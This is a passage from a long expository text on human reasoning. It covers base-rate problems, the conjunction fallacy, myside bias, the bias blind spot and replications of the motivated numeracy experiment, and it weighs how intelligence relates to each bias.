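Part of the difference comes from measurement. The Luxembourg reasoning test had only 12 questions and a reliability of .43. A single problem scored right or wrong is also a noisy measure, and one that 98 per cent of people fail can hardly separate the able from the less able.

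Noise does not fully explain the weak correlation in Luxembourg. Based on the reliabilities in the Atlanta study, a single problem like Linda should correlate about .17 with a reasoning test as noisy as the one in Luxembourg. The actual correlation of .03 is clearly lower, since with 2,643 students chance would shift it by only about .04 in either direction. The Luxembourg students were younger, and they had to rank three statements instead of choosing between two, which may have made it harder to see how the statements were related.

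Other students received the HIV problem with counts of people instead of percentages, a format that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage introduced and called natural frequencies. Of these students, 10 or 11 per cent solved it, depending on the accompanying diagram. The correlation between success and intelligence rose to .09 with one diagram and .13 with the other, and the correlation with mathematical skill rose to .22 and .21. A review of 35 studies found a larger gain from natural frequencies, with about 24 per cent of people solving problems in that format and 4 per cent solving those that used percentages.

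Bruckmaier and colleagues conclude that students can apply their skills only when the wording makes the problem accessible to them. In the easier version, the correlations between ability and giving the standard answer were still low, but they had become positive. Findings from other studies differ on whether intelligence helps mainly with natural frequencies or equally with natural frequencies and probabilities.

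### Reflective people and base rates

The stereotype problems are flawed because, unlike the disease problems, they omit how much more often the description fits one group than the other. In one of Burgoyne and colleagues' problems, Kurt works long hours on Wall Street, wears Armani suits and comes from a group of 3 people who live in condos and 997 who live in farmhouses. Suppose that his description fits people in condos 300 times as often as people in farmhouses, which is not absurd. The odds that he lives in a condo are then 300 × 3 to 997, or nearly even, so neither answer is a mistake. Only 17 per cent gave the official answer, the farmhouse.

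Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, first asked 80 students at the University of Lisbon what percentage of engineers and what percentage of lawyers enjoy reading science fiction and writing code. They then described a person with these tastes from a group of engineers and lawyers. They set the numbers of each to suit the student's own estimates, so that the correct chance of the person being an engineer was always 25, 50 or 75 per cent. For example, a student who said 90 per cent of engineers and 30 per cent of lawyers might be told that the group had 10 engineers and 90 lawyers. By those estimates, 9 engineers and 27 lawyers fit the description, so the chance that the person is an engineer is 9 in 36, or 25 per cent.

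The students gave base rates some weight. Their average answers were 33, 47 and 56 per cent when the correct answers were 25, 50 and 75. They were least accurate when the base rate and the description pointed to the same group, perhaps because they averaged the two pieces of information. For example, if 60 per cent of a group are engineers, and the description fits engineers twice as often as lawyers, the correct answer is 75 per cent. That is higher than both the base rate and the 67 per cent that the description would justify if the two groups were equal in size, so averaging the two gives too low an answer.

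Students who scored high on the CRT missed the correct answers by 17 points on average, compared with 23 for low scorers. But the high scorers' wrong answers were mostly too low. When the researchers let answers that were too high cancel out answers that were too low, high scorers were 12 points too low on average and the lowest scorers less than 1 point too low. Students with higher scores on a short Raven's test also made smaller errors, but Raven's scores did not predict the size of errors once the researchers took CRT scores into account.

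Ferreira and colleagues see the low answers as a sign that reflective people give base rates slightly too little weight, but their data do not settle this. A low answer means too little weight on the base rate when the base rate agrees with the description, but too much when the two conflict, and the average combines both kinds of problem. The result is also only just significant (p = .03) in a small sample. The finding that reflective people make smaller errors is more plausible because it agrees with other research.

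### Are the textbook answers right?

The experiments on Jo, Linda and medical tests are famous because they seem to show that people reason badly. According to *Reason and Rationality*, an overview of the debate, one common interpretation is that the results have "bleak implications" and that ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple shortcuts instead. Cohen, Gigerenzer and other critics dispute this, and their objections are stronger for some of the problems than for others.

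Cohen was among those who doubted that people should use every base rate an experimenter gives them. The usual example is the cab problem. In a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are Green and 15 per cent Blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness, who is right 80 per cent of the time, says it was Blue. Bayes' rule gives a 41 per cent chance that the cab was Blue (0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, and 0.12 ÷ 0.29 = 0.41). Critics argue that the share of Green cabs in the city has no clear bearing on this accident, because it may differ from the share on that street at night or among drivers who flee. Michael Birnbaum showed that the answer can also change with the statistical model of how the witness makes the judgement.

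This objection is reasonable for the cab problem but much weaker for the AIDS problem, which states that the researchers chose the person to test at random. People use base rates more when the rates have an obvious causal link to the outcome. This could mean that they are good at picking relevant information, or that they miss it when its role is not obvious.

Gigerenzer objects that some statisticians use "probability" only for how often something happens in a long series of cases. For them, "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no clear meaning, so no answer can break a law of probability. He also points out that mathematicians once changed their theories when they conflicted with the judgement of reasonable people. But many people talk about the chances of single events, and a person who bets on them can lose money by giving inconsistent probabilities.

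The conversational objection applies best to the Linda problem. Listeners assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, so participants may think they are meant to use the details about Linda's politics. When they see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", they may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. "And" is also ambiguous, since a person who invites "neighbours and relatives" to a party is inviting both groups, not only the neighbours who are also relatives. "Probable" can mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech.

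Changes in wording reduce the conjunction fallacy. Ralph Hertwig and Valerie Chase found that its rate fell from 78 to 42 per cent when people estimated the probabilities instead of ranking the statements. It also becomes less common when people imagine 200 women who fit Linda's description and think about how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

But the conjunction fallacy does not disappear when the wording is clearer. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the first statement to make clear that it left open whether Linda was a feminist, 57 per cent of participants still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable.

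In another of their problems, which Burgoyne and colleagues also used, someone rolls a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. People bet on a sequence, such as RGRRR or GRGRRR, hoping that it will appear somewhere in the results. The longer of these sequences contains the shorter one, so the shorter one wins whenever the longer one does. Only 25 per cent of people in the Atlanta study chose the shorter sequence, the same percentage as answered the Linda problem correctly. The longer sequence has more greens, and so looks more like what such a die would produce. Ambiguous language explains some of the conjunction fallacy, but it cannot easily explain this mistake, because the problem has no character sketch and no "and" between two descriptions.

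### Using ability as evidence

In 1999 and 2000, Stanovich and West proposed that differences in ability could help to settle such disputes. They started from Slovic and Tversky's proposal that people should come to accept a principle as they understand a problem better, and called this the understanding/acceptance principle. Researchers can apply it by explaining the arguments for a standard answer and seeing whether people move towards it, or by checking whether people who are already better at understanding problems give that answer more often.

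The second method relies on Spearman's finding that scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively. If an exam's answer key is wrong on one question, the best students will tend to have that question marked wrong. Similarly, if psychologists marked a reasoning task by a mistaken standard, more able people should do worse on it.

This test mostly supported the textbook answers. In the two 1998 experiments that Stanovich and West drew on, students with higher SAT scores were more likely to give the textbook answer on each of eight tasks, including the four-card selection task, judging arguments fairly and avoiding outcome bias. On the Linda problem, students who avoided the conjunction fallacy scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT than those who committed it.

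Some critics had used the same reasoning. Norman Wetherick, who defended the usual answer to the selection task, wrote in 1971 that the problem would be worth investigating if people who gave the textbook answer turned out to be more intelligent. Stanovich and West found that they were, with a correlation of .39. Cohen had similarly argued that conservatism, or slowness to change one's estimates, was no defect, citing a study in which abler people were just as slow as others.

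On the AIDS and cab problems, more able students gave the textbook answer less often, and students did not shift strongly towards it when Stanovich and West explained the case for it. Stanovich and West accepted that such a result could mean that the textbook standard was wrong or that others were equally reasonable. They did not see this pattern for every principle they considered. On framing problems, people became more consistent when researchers made them take more time or give reasons for their choice.

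But this conclusion is hard to accept for the AIDS problem. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 4,995 others get a false alarm, so about 2 per cent of those with a positive test are ill. That count doesn't depend on anyone's intelligence. Critics can question whether a real patient resembles a person chosen at random, but this problem states that the choice was random. Abler people's answers are poor evidence for a standard when hardly anyone understands the problem. An argument may also fail to change people's minds because it is badly explained. The Luxembourg results support this reading, because abler students were more likely to give the standard answer once the problem was in a form that some of them could follow. The students' resistance counts for a little more in the cab problem, where the dispute is about which numbers belong in the calculation.

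Critics also question the positive results. Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden wrote in 1991 that nothing supported the idea that people would follow the textbook rules if they had more mental capacity. Stanovich and West's correlations provide that support for some tasks, but on others ability makes no difference. The psychologist Earl Hunt saw the correlations as another case of people who do well on one test of abstract thinking tending to do well on others. A person who does well on the SAT has learned to ignore the story in a question and look for the formal problem, and the same habit leads to the textbook answer about Linda. On this view, the other participants may be interpreting the question as they would in conversation, and the correlation shows only who is better at guessing what a tester wants.

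This is a serious reply for the Linda problem, whose wording is ambiguous. It is less convincing for the die problem, where a person who wants to win has no reason to prefer the longer sequence however they interpret the question.

A deeper objection follows from Cohen's position that ordinary people's intuitions set the standards of reasoning. If the majority sets the standard, a clever minority has no special authority. Stanovich and West replied that the critics apply this idea selectively, questioning a standard when most people fail to meet it but never when most people meet it, although an experimenter could be wrong in either case. Using abler people's answers as evidence for a standard requires only that they be right more often than others, not that they be infallible. But their answers are then only one piece of evidence among several, and weaker than a proof that one sequence contains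 another or a count of how many people with a positive test are ill.

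## Myside bias and blindness to one's own bias

Myside bias is the tendency to produce, seek or judge evidence in favour of one's existing opinion. A juror who already believes the defendant is guilty may accept a shaky witness for the prosecution but find fault with an equally shaky one for the defence. Problems like those about Linda or the AIDS test have a correct answer, but people can reasonably support or oppose many policies, so researchers compare how a person treats the two sides. They have asked people to write arguments, grade other people's arguments, criticise flawed studies, and judge facts that touch on their own habits or identity. Stanovich and West regard avoiding this bias as one of the rational thinking skills least related to intelligence.

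### Writing arguments for both sides

David Perkins and colleagues identified myside bias in the 1980s. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes twelve of the group's experiments. Participants read a question about a current social or political issue, gave a quick yes or no, and then wrote down every point they could think of, even points that might not count in the end. The researchers chose issues that had plenty of arguments on both sides and required no special knowledge. They avoided the word "argument", which might have made people defensive. Two judges counted the separate lines of argument for each side, and their counts correlated .70 for people's own side and .93 for the other side.

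In a 1985 study, Perkins compared first-year and fourth-year students in high school, college and graduate school. Students gave only about a tenth of an argument more for each year of education. But how well they argued correlated substantially with IQ, which suggested that everyday reasoning might depend mostly on intelligence.

To test this, Perkins's group interviewed 20 high school students one at a time and gave them a short written IQ test. On average the students offered 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other side. IQ correlated .53 with the number of own-side arguments. Its correlation with the number of other-side arguments was −.18, not significantly different from zero. Perkins concluded that intelligent people use their intelligence mainly to support their own positions.

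A sample of 20 people is weak support for that conclusion, because a correlation of −.18 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.6 to .3. Also, most students gave no more than one argument for the other side, which left little variation for IQ to predict.

The interviewer then pressed the students to develop their thinking, using general prompts that gave no information about the issue. The students gave, on average, another 4.9 arguments for the other side, seven times as many as they had first offered, and the other side's share of all their arguments rose from 16 to 45 per cent. They had neglected the other side even though they could think of arguments for it. IQ correlated .64 with the number of extra own-side arguments and .40 with the number of extra other-side arguments. The second correlation was not significant, but it weakly suggests that abler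 students can see the other side's case when prompted but don't look for it otherwise.

Practice in arguing does not necessarily reduce myside bias. Perkins's group tested 33 high school students before and after two semesters of a debate class that taught them to attend to both sides. The students' own-side arguments rose from an average of 2.7 to 3.7, but their other-side arguments stayed at 0.5. The group also designed a 16-lesson course in which students practised finding reasons against their own position, and their other-side arguments rose from 1.2 to 2.3. Two of the classes differed in IQ but gained about equally.

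In 2003 Maggie Toplak and Stanovich tested whether people favour their own side even when told to argue both. In one problem, a year of university cost $12,000, of which students paid about $3,500 and taxpayers paid the rest. Participants wrote arguments for and against making students pay the full cost. They wrote more arguments for the side they favoured, and the size of the imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability.

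This result differs slightly from Perkins's, and part of the difference may come from how researchers measure bias. Suppose one person writes four arguments for their own side and two for the other, while a second person writes two and one. Subtracting one number from the other gives the first person a larger imbalance, but both people have given a third of their arguments to the other side. More able people tend to write more arguments, so they can look more biased by subtraction and no more biased by proportion. Neither method gives much evidence that they are less biased.

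Intelligence also doesn't seem to change the kind of evidence people use. In 2005 Stanovich and three colleagues asked people to explain the cause of a social problem, such as why criminals reoffend, and then to give evidence for and against their theory. High and low scorers used very similar kinds of evidence.

Most of these participants were university students, but their narrow range of ability probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlations. Some of the correlations were zero, and belief bias did correlate with ability in similar samples.

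### Judging studies and other people's arguments

People may favour their own side when they write because its arguments come to mind more easily, but that can't explain why they also favour it when researchers supply the arguments. In experiments from 1997 onwards, the psychologist Paul Klaczynski and colleagues gave people descriptions of invented, flawed studies, some with conclusions that suited the reader's opinions and some with conclusions that did not. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds. But people criticised the unwelcome studies more severely than the welcome ones, and the difference was about as large among those with high verbal ability as among those with low.

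Stanovich and West told participants that some students had thought aloud about abortion, and asked them to grade the students' reasoning. According to *Myside bias*, an online description of the task, each participant graded four paragraphs. One contained four arguments against abortion, one contained four in favour, and the other two contained two arguments from each side. The researchers converted the grades to numbers and calculated each participant's bias score by taking the grade for the one-sided paragraph that matched the participant's view and subtracting the grade for the one that opposed it.

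Experts had judged the arguments to be about equal in quality, but participants gave clearly higher grades to the ones they agreed with. They also preferred one-sided paragraphs to balanced ones. Neither tendency was more common among people with lower ability scores, and the results were similar for arguments about lowering the drinking age. The content of a person's opinion and how strongly they held it did predict the size of their myside bias.

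Some favouritism of this sort is reasonable. Suppose a doctor has good grounds for being 90 per cent sure that a drug works, and that 80 per cent of studies are sound and always reach the right conclusion, while the rest are equally likely to come out either way. By Bayes' rule, a study that finds the drug effective has an 88 per cent chance of being sound, but one that finds it useless has only a 44 per cent chance, so the doctor is right to be more suspicious of the second study.

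This defence has limits. Klaczynski's studies had flaws that a careful reader could see in the descriptions, and a prior opinion is no reason to overlook such flaws in a study whose conclusion one likes. The doctor's 90 per cent also has to come from evidence, and a strong feeling about abortion is not a probability based on evidence. But the defence complicates the comparison between abler people and others, because if abler people's opinions are better founded on average, the same amount of favouritism could be less of a mistake for them.

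### Habits, votes and a dangerous car

Stanovich and West asked students about their habits and backgrounds and about related factual claims. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is bad for health, and students who drank more were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. More religious students were more likely to think religion makes people honest. Students who had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorism.

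The researchers found such differences on 15 issues. They then split the students into groups with higher and lower ability scores, and the bias was not smaller in the higher-scoring group on any of the issues.

People who doubt that smoke is dangerous may be more willing to smoke, so a difference of opinion between smokers and non-smokers doesn't prove that smoking distorts judgement. Even so, if intelligence led people to follow the evidence, more able smokers and non-smokers should have agreed more closely than less able ones, at least on a question as well settled as this. Splitting the students into halves makes such a difference harder to detect, because it treats a student just above the middle the same as the highest scorer.

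The experiment with the two dangerous cars avoids the problem that people choose whether to smoke, because Stanovich and West randomly assigned which version each person read. Support for a ban was 27 percentage points higher for the German car in America than for the Ford Explorer in Germany. The gap was wider on whether the car should be allowed on the streets like any other, with 73.7 per cent against allowing the German car in America and 39.2 per cent against allowing the Ford in Germany. Both versions used the Ford Explorer's real accident figure.

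Students above the median in ability showed the same bias as those below it. Intelligence does reduce belief bias, but people in belief-bias experiments are told to set their beliefs aside, and the students given the car problem were not.

Loyalty to one's own country may not explain the whole gap, because some Americans may have been reluctant to tell Germany what to do. Asking them whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous Japanese car would help show how much of the difference comes from this reluctance and how much from favouring an American product.

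### Telling bias from ignorance

People may wrongly reject a claim about climate change because of bias or simply because they lack knowledge. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates the two. People mark 20 factual claims as true or false, ten about climate and energy and ten about migration and crime. For half of the claims the correct answer suits the German political left, and for the other half it suits the right. The table gives one example of each kind.

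| | Correct answer suits the left | Correct answer suits the right |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Summer ice covered about a third more of the Arctic in 1980 than it does today | An electric vehicle takes more energy to produce than one with a combustion engine |
| False claim | Germany's carbon dioxide emissions per person are much lower than China's | Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year |

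The test gives two scores. One, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people can tell a real signal from noise. It measures how well a person can tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The other score, b′, measures whether the person does better when the truth suits one side:

b′ = z(share correct when the answer suits the right) − z(share correct when the answer suits the left)

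Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Two people who each accept 7 of 10 true claims and 3 of 10 false ones both have a d′ of 1.05. If the first correctly judges 7 of the 10 claims that suit the right and 7 of the 10 that suit the left, that person's b′ is 0. If the second correctly judges 9 that suit the right and 5 that suit the left, that person's b′ is 1.28, which indicates a right-wing bias. A negative b′ would indicate a left-wing bias.

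Stolp and colleagues developed the test on 446 people and then gave it to 1,359 others, chosen to resemble the German population in education, voting, age and gender. People's values and party loyalties together explained almost half of the variation in b′. Values predicted b′ better than party loyalties did, and the strongest predictors were worry about immigration and concern for the environment.

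Education and political knowledge had much weaker links with bias. More educated people's answers leaned slightly further to the left, with correlations of −.16 on climate and −.23 on migration and crime. The size of the bias, regardless of direction, had a correlation of .01 with education and .15 with political knowledge, so people who knew more about politics were very slightly more biased. The correlation with political knowledge should have been negative if bias came mainly from ignorance. Some researchers on political reasoning argue that people use their knowledge to defend their side, which would make the correlation positive, but .15 is too small to give that view much support.

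Stolp and colleagues did not measure IQ. People with higher IQ scores tend to stay in education longer and to know more, so the results make a strong link between intelligence and this kind of bias less likely, but they do not test it directly. The closest measure of judgement in the data, d′, had a reliability of only .23 in the first sample, compared with .65 for b′. Such low reliability pulls correlations with d′ towards zero, whatever the true relationship.

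The size of the bias is also hard to interpret, because some claims were easier than others. In the first sample, people answered correctly about 76 per cent of the time on the claims about migration and crime that suited the political right, and 52 per cent of the time on those that suited the left. A person with no political leaning might therefore get a positive b′ because the claims that suited one side were easier. Stolp and colleagues showed that political leaning still predicted which claims people answered correctly after allowing for each claim's difficulty. That supports the existence of the bias, but it does not correct each person's score.

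People who leaned one way on climate tended to lean the same way on migration and crime (a correlation of .35), but the size of a person's bias on one topic correlated only .10 with its size on the other. If a single general trait, such as intelligence, explained that .10 correlation, that trait could correlate only about .3 (the square root of .10) with the size of the bias on either topic. The low correlation may partly reflect noise and the uneven difficulty of the claims. It would also be expected if myside bias depends more on how much a person cares about an issue than on any general trait of their thinking. This fits the finding that the strength of people's opinions on abortion predicted their bias.

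### The bias blind spot

People who know about these biases could try to correct for them, but most think the biases mainly affect others. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked people to read short descriptions of biases and rate how much they and the average American showed each one. People rated themselves as less biased, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Most people can't be much less biased than average, so at least some of them must be wrong.

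In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich tested whether intelligence helps people avoid the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. They described biases such as base-rate neglect and outcome bias to university students, and asked how likely they and the average student at their university were to show them. The blind spot was no smaller among more able students, and if anything it was larger. In the first study, of 482 students, its size correlated at between about .10 and .26 with SAT scores, the Cognitive Reflection Test, enjoyment of thinking, and willingness to consider opposing evidence.

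The New Yorker reported the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", and many readers took it to mean that clever people are more biased in general. *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the reasoning forum LessWrong, includes a detailed correction. The finding concerned only what people think about their own biases. West and colleagues had stated that most biases psychologists study are weaker among more able people or unrelated to ability.

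Contributors to the discussion also raised a more serious objection. If able people are less prone to bias than their fellow students, they are right to say so, and researchers should not count this as a blind spot. West and colleagues had anticipated this, so they used biases that had shown no link with ability in earlier research and tested the students on the biases themselves. They found very little sign that abler students did better. But contributors pointed out that students with higher SAT scores were significantly less biased on three of the nine questions, which covered outcome bias, myside bias and anchoring. The effects were tiny, but with only one or two questions for each bias, even a real advantage would look small. The result for myside bias is a minor exception to earlier findings of no link with ability.

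West and colleagues suggested that able people are used to doing better than others on mental tasks, so they expect to be less prone to a bias that sounds like a mistake in such a task. On this account, their error is to expect their usual advantage on some of the few tasks where they don't have it.

Later results on ability and the blind spot were mixed. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a standard questionnaire that mostly covered social biases, such as stereotyping and taking credit for success. They found no link between the blind spot and verbal SAT scores, and a small negative one with mathematics scores. Both teams used SAT scores that students reported themselves and may have misremembered or inflated.

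Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, measured ability with a test. Their two experiments included 1,057 Canadian and American adults and covered 18 social and cognitive biases. Participants rated how much they and the average person taking the survey showed each bias, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). In the first experiment, people rated themselves as less biased than others on every item, with average ratings of 4.20 for themselves and 4.73 for others.

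More able people had a slightly larger blind spot, with a correlation of .20 in both experiments. In the first, someone one standard deviation above average in ability had a blind spot about 0.2 points larger than average on the seven-point scale. The source of the difference changed between experiments, however. In the first, more able participants rated themselves as less biased than less able participants rated themselves, but both groups rated other people about the same. In the second, more able participants rated themselves no differently but rated other people as more biased. The larger blind spot may therefore reflect two separate tendencies, or the separate results for self-ratings and ratings of others may be less stable than the correlation of .20 suggests.

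Mandel and colleagues also tested whether abler people's confidence was justified. In the second experiment, 404 people took tests of six of the biases, and each person saw one of two versions. Abler people showed less anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias. Stanovich and West had found the first two to be independent of ability, and the results may differ because ability varies more among adults than among students. Abler people were no better at avoiding the conjunction fallacy, the halo effect (judging attractive people too kindly) or the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances.

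Differences in actual bias did not explain why more able people had a larger blind spot. People who considered themselves less prone to a bias were not less prone to it, except for the halo effect. Mandel and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that people with a large blind spot are simply less biased. The test was weak because it had only one question for each bias, but it does make it unlikely that accurate self-knowledge is the main reason for the larger blind spot.

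Mandel and colleagues also considered an explanation proposed by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, that people judge themselves by looking inward for biased motives, which are hard to notice, but judge others by how people generally behave. They found that people relied more on general behaviour than on introspection when judging both themselves and others, though slightly less so for themselves. Reliance on introspection correlated only .11 with the blind spot, and the correlation disappeared once they controlled for ability and thinking style.

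They favour an explanation based on how participants understand the questions. A typical item states that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, then asks how far the average person shows it. Participants who believe the statement will give the average person a high rating, but it does not commit them to any view of themselves. On this reading, the blind spot may be largely a product of the questionnaire, and people may be less mistaken about themselves in ordinary life.

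Two results led Mandel and colleagues to this view. People's ratings of themselves varied more than their ratings of others, as one would expect if the description constrained ratings of others more. Also, in the first experiment, 74 per cent of people gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, but only 50 per cent rated themselves that high. In the second experiment, the figures were 78 and 62 per cent.

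Neither result is strong evidence. If people rate others higher on average, more of their ratings of others will nearly always fall above the middle, whatever the cause. Self-ratings should vary more in any case, because each person rates a different individual, while everyone rates the same "average person". Pronin, Lin and Ross's first study, in which people also rated one of their parents, provides better support. People rated their parents about the same as themselves, and the gap appeared only with the average American. This fits the idea that a general statement mostly influences judgements about people in general, although loyalty to a parent would have the same effect.

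The way people read the questions also doesn't obviously explain why abler people have a larger blind spot. Perhaps they read the descriptions more carefully and apply them to others more fully. That would fit Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, where abler people rated others as more biased, but not the first, where they rated themselves as less biased. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion proposed testing West and colleagues' explanation by adding a sentence to each description stating that intelligent people are just as likely as anyone else to show the bias. If abler people rate themselves as less biased only because they expect to do well on mental tasks, their blind spot should then be no larger than other people's.

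## Do better reasoners read political data more selectively?

Stanovich and West found that students of higher ability favour their own side about as much as other students do. Some researchers go further and argue that skilled reasoners are the most biased people on political questions, because they are better at finding support for what they want to believe. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment first reported in a 2013 working paper. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked Americans to read a small table of numbers about gun control and concluded that liberals and conservatives with the best number skills disagreed most about what it showed. Psychologists call this effect motivated numeracy.

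### A table about gun control

Participants read that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers had compared cities that had recently introduced such a ban with cities that had not, and counted how many saw crime rise or fall in the next year. One version of the table had these figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
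| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The question was whether cities with a ban were more likely than the others to see a decrease in crime or an increase. They were more likely to see a decrease, since crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75 per cent) and in 107 of the 128 without one (84 per cent). A hasty reader will probably choose the increase, because crime rose in about three times as many cities with a ban as it fell in (223 against 75), and in more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one (223 against 107). These counts don't allow for the difference in size between the two groups.

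Kahan and colleagues made a second version by swapping the column headings, so that the ban appeared to increase crime. Two more versions used the same numbers for a non-political topic, a skin cream that might cure a rash or make it worse. Each of 1,111 American adults saw one version. The researchers combined party loyalty and ideology into a single political scale. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, including the three CRT questions, and the average score was 3.7. Numeracy is narrower than IQ but overlaps with it.

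Kahan and colleagues expected numerate liberals and conservatives to disagree about the facts more than less numerate ones do. If people disagreed because they could not follow the evidence, the numerate should disagree less. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but a person who holds an opinion their group rejects can lose the trust of friends and colleagues. People therefore have a strong reason to agree with their own group, and numerate people are better equipped to do so. Kahan and colleagues regard this as rational for the individual, though harmful to a democracy when everyone does it. It may serve instrumental rationality at the expense of epistemic rationality.

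According to the proposed explanation, a liberal who glances at the table above gets the misleading impression that the ban increases crime. Because that is unwelcome, the liberal looks again and, if numerate enough, works out the percentages. When the headings are swapped, the ban seems at first to reduce crime, so the same person stops there and gets the answer wrong. The reverse happens with conservatives. Numeracy should therefore help mainly when the right answer is the one the reader wants.

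The answers roughly fitted this prediction. Overall, 59 per cent of people chose the wrong answer. Among the top tenth for numeracy, 75 per cent got the skin cream problem right but only 57 per cent got the gun problem right. The next table compares highly numerate people (seven right answers out of nine) with less numerate people (three out of nine). It gives the researchers' model estimates, with margins of error, of how many percentage points more likely the highly numerate were to read the gun table correctly.

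| | Right answer suits their side | Right answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their political side than when it did not. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. There was no meaningful political gap on the skin cream problem.

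The main finding, the 20-point difference between those two gaps, has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be as low as 4 or as high as 36. Only about 110 people scored seven or more on numeracy, fewer than 30 for each version of the problem, so the estimate relies heavily on the statistical model. Kahan and colleagues say in the working paper that they chose a curved relationship between numeracy and accuracy after looking at a plot of the answers. This is common practice, but it makes a chance pattern more likely to look real.

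### Repeating the experiment

Researchers disagree about how often later studies have confirmed the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successful replications. Kahan and Peters repeated their own experiment with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on several issues, including health care and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood ran three studies about gun laws, and Nurse and Grant gave 504 Australians a version about climate change. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite only the Australian study as a successful replication by an independent team, along with six failures and three mixed results.

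Part of the disagreement is over what "motivated numeracy" means. Connor and colleagues use the term for any tendency to read tables in favour of one's own side. They therefore say that they reproduced it, even though they found no sign that the tendency grows with skill, which is the stronger claim.

The first reported failure to replicate was a weak test. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found a general bias towards people's own side but no effect of numeracy. They had only 55 participants, far too few to show whether a political gap is wider among numerate people than among others. In an email that a statistics blog later printed in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan fairly objected that it was misleading to speak of a failed replication when the studies differed so much in size, design and the range of people tested.

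Emil Persson and colleagues ran one of the larger follow-up studies, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), testing 3,000 people with an analysis fixed in advance. They found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap in how people read data, though Stagnaro and colleagues class the results as mixed.

Kahan and Peters had argued that a proper test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, and that the failures might come from small samples of whoever was available. Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They used a probability sample, in which researchers select people at random instead of taking volunteers, and checked with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. They had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as the original study. Each person answered one problem about gun control, health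 care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The problems used the same numbers as the original study.

People showed political bias, as they were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their side. But numeracy improved accuracy by about the same amount whether the right answer was welcome or unwelcome (estimated effects of .111 and .110; p = .94 for the difference). On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was larger among less numerate people. It was 19 points among those with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although this difference could be due to chance (p = .089).

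Connor and colleagues tested 746 people outside the United States, most of them British, using a table that showed whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants had made radicalisation more or less common. People again read the table in favour of their own outlook, and the bias was no larger among the more numerate. This result is less informative than the American one. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, and their numeracy test, on which the average score was 5.4 out of 7, was too easy to separate good scorers from excellent ones. Participants also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before they saw the table, which the original study did not require.

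### Why the results differ

Sample size explains some of the differences between studies. As with framing effects, showing that a gap grows with skill takes far more people than showing the gap itself, so small studies will sometimes find a large increase and sometimes none, whether or not the gap really grows.

The difficulty of the problem could also matter, since Kahan's explanation requires a first impression that is wrong. In a 2020 experiment, 1,202 Americans recruited online each read six tables, some political and some not, with numbers that were easy, intermediate or hard to compare. People did better when the answer suited their politics. This gap was about as large on easy tables as on hard ones, and it did not vary with numeracy. But comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the right answer, so a numerate person who disliked that first impression and looked again would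 only have confirmed it. The experiment is good evidence that political bias does not need a difficult problem, but it is a weak test of the process that Kahan and colleagues described.

The results may also depend on how researchers measure a person's side. Most use party and ideology, which are imperfect guides to what someone thinks about a particular policy. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, asked 1,000 American adults for their opinion about gun control or a new skin cream before showing them the figures. Political outlook correlated only .24 with the belief that gun control increases crime. Numeracy did not increase bias when Yu and Opfer measured political outlook, but when they used prior opinion, more numerate people had a larger advantage if the data agreed with them. This was also true for the skin cream, which suggests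 that the effect doesn't depend on political identity.

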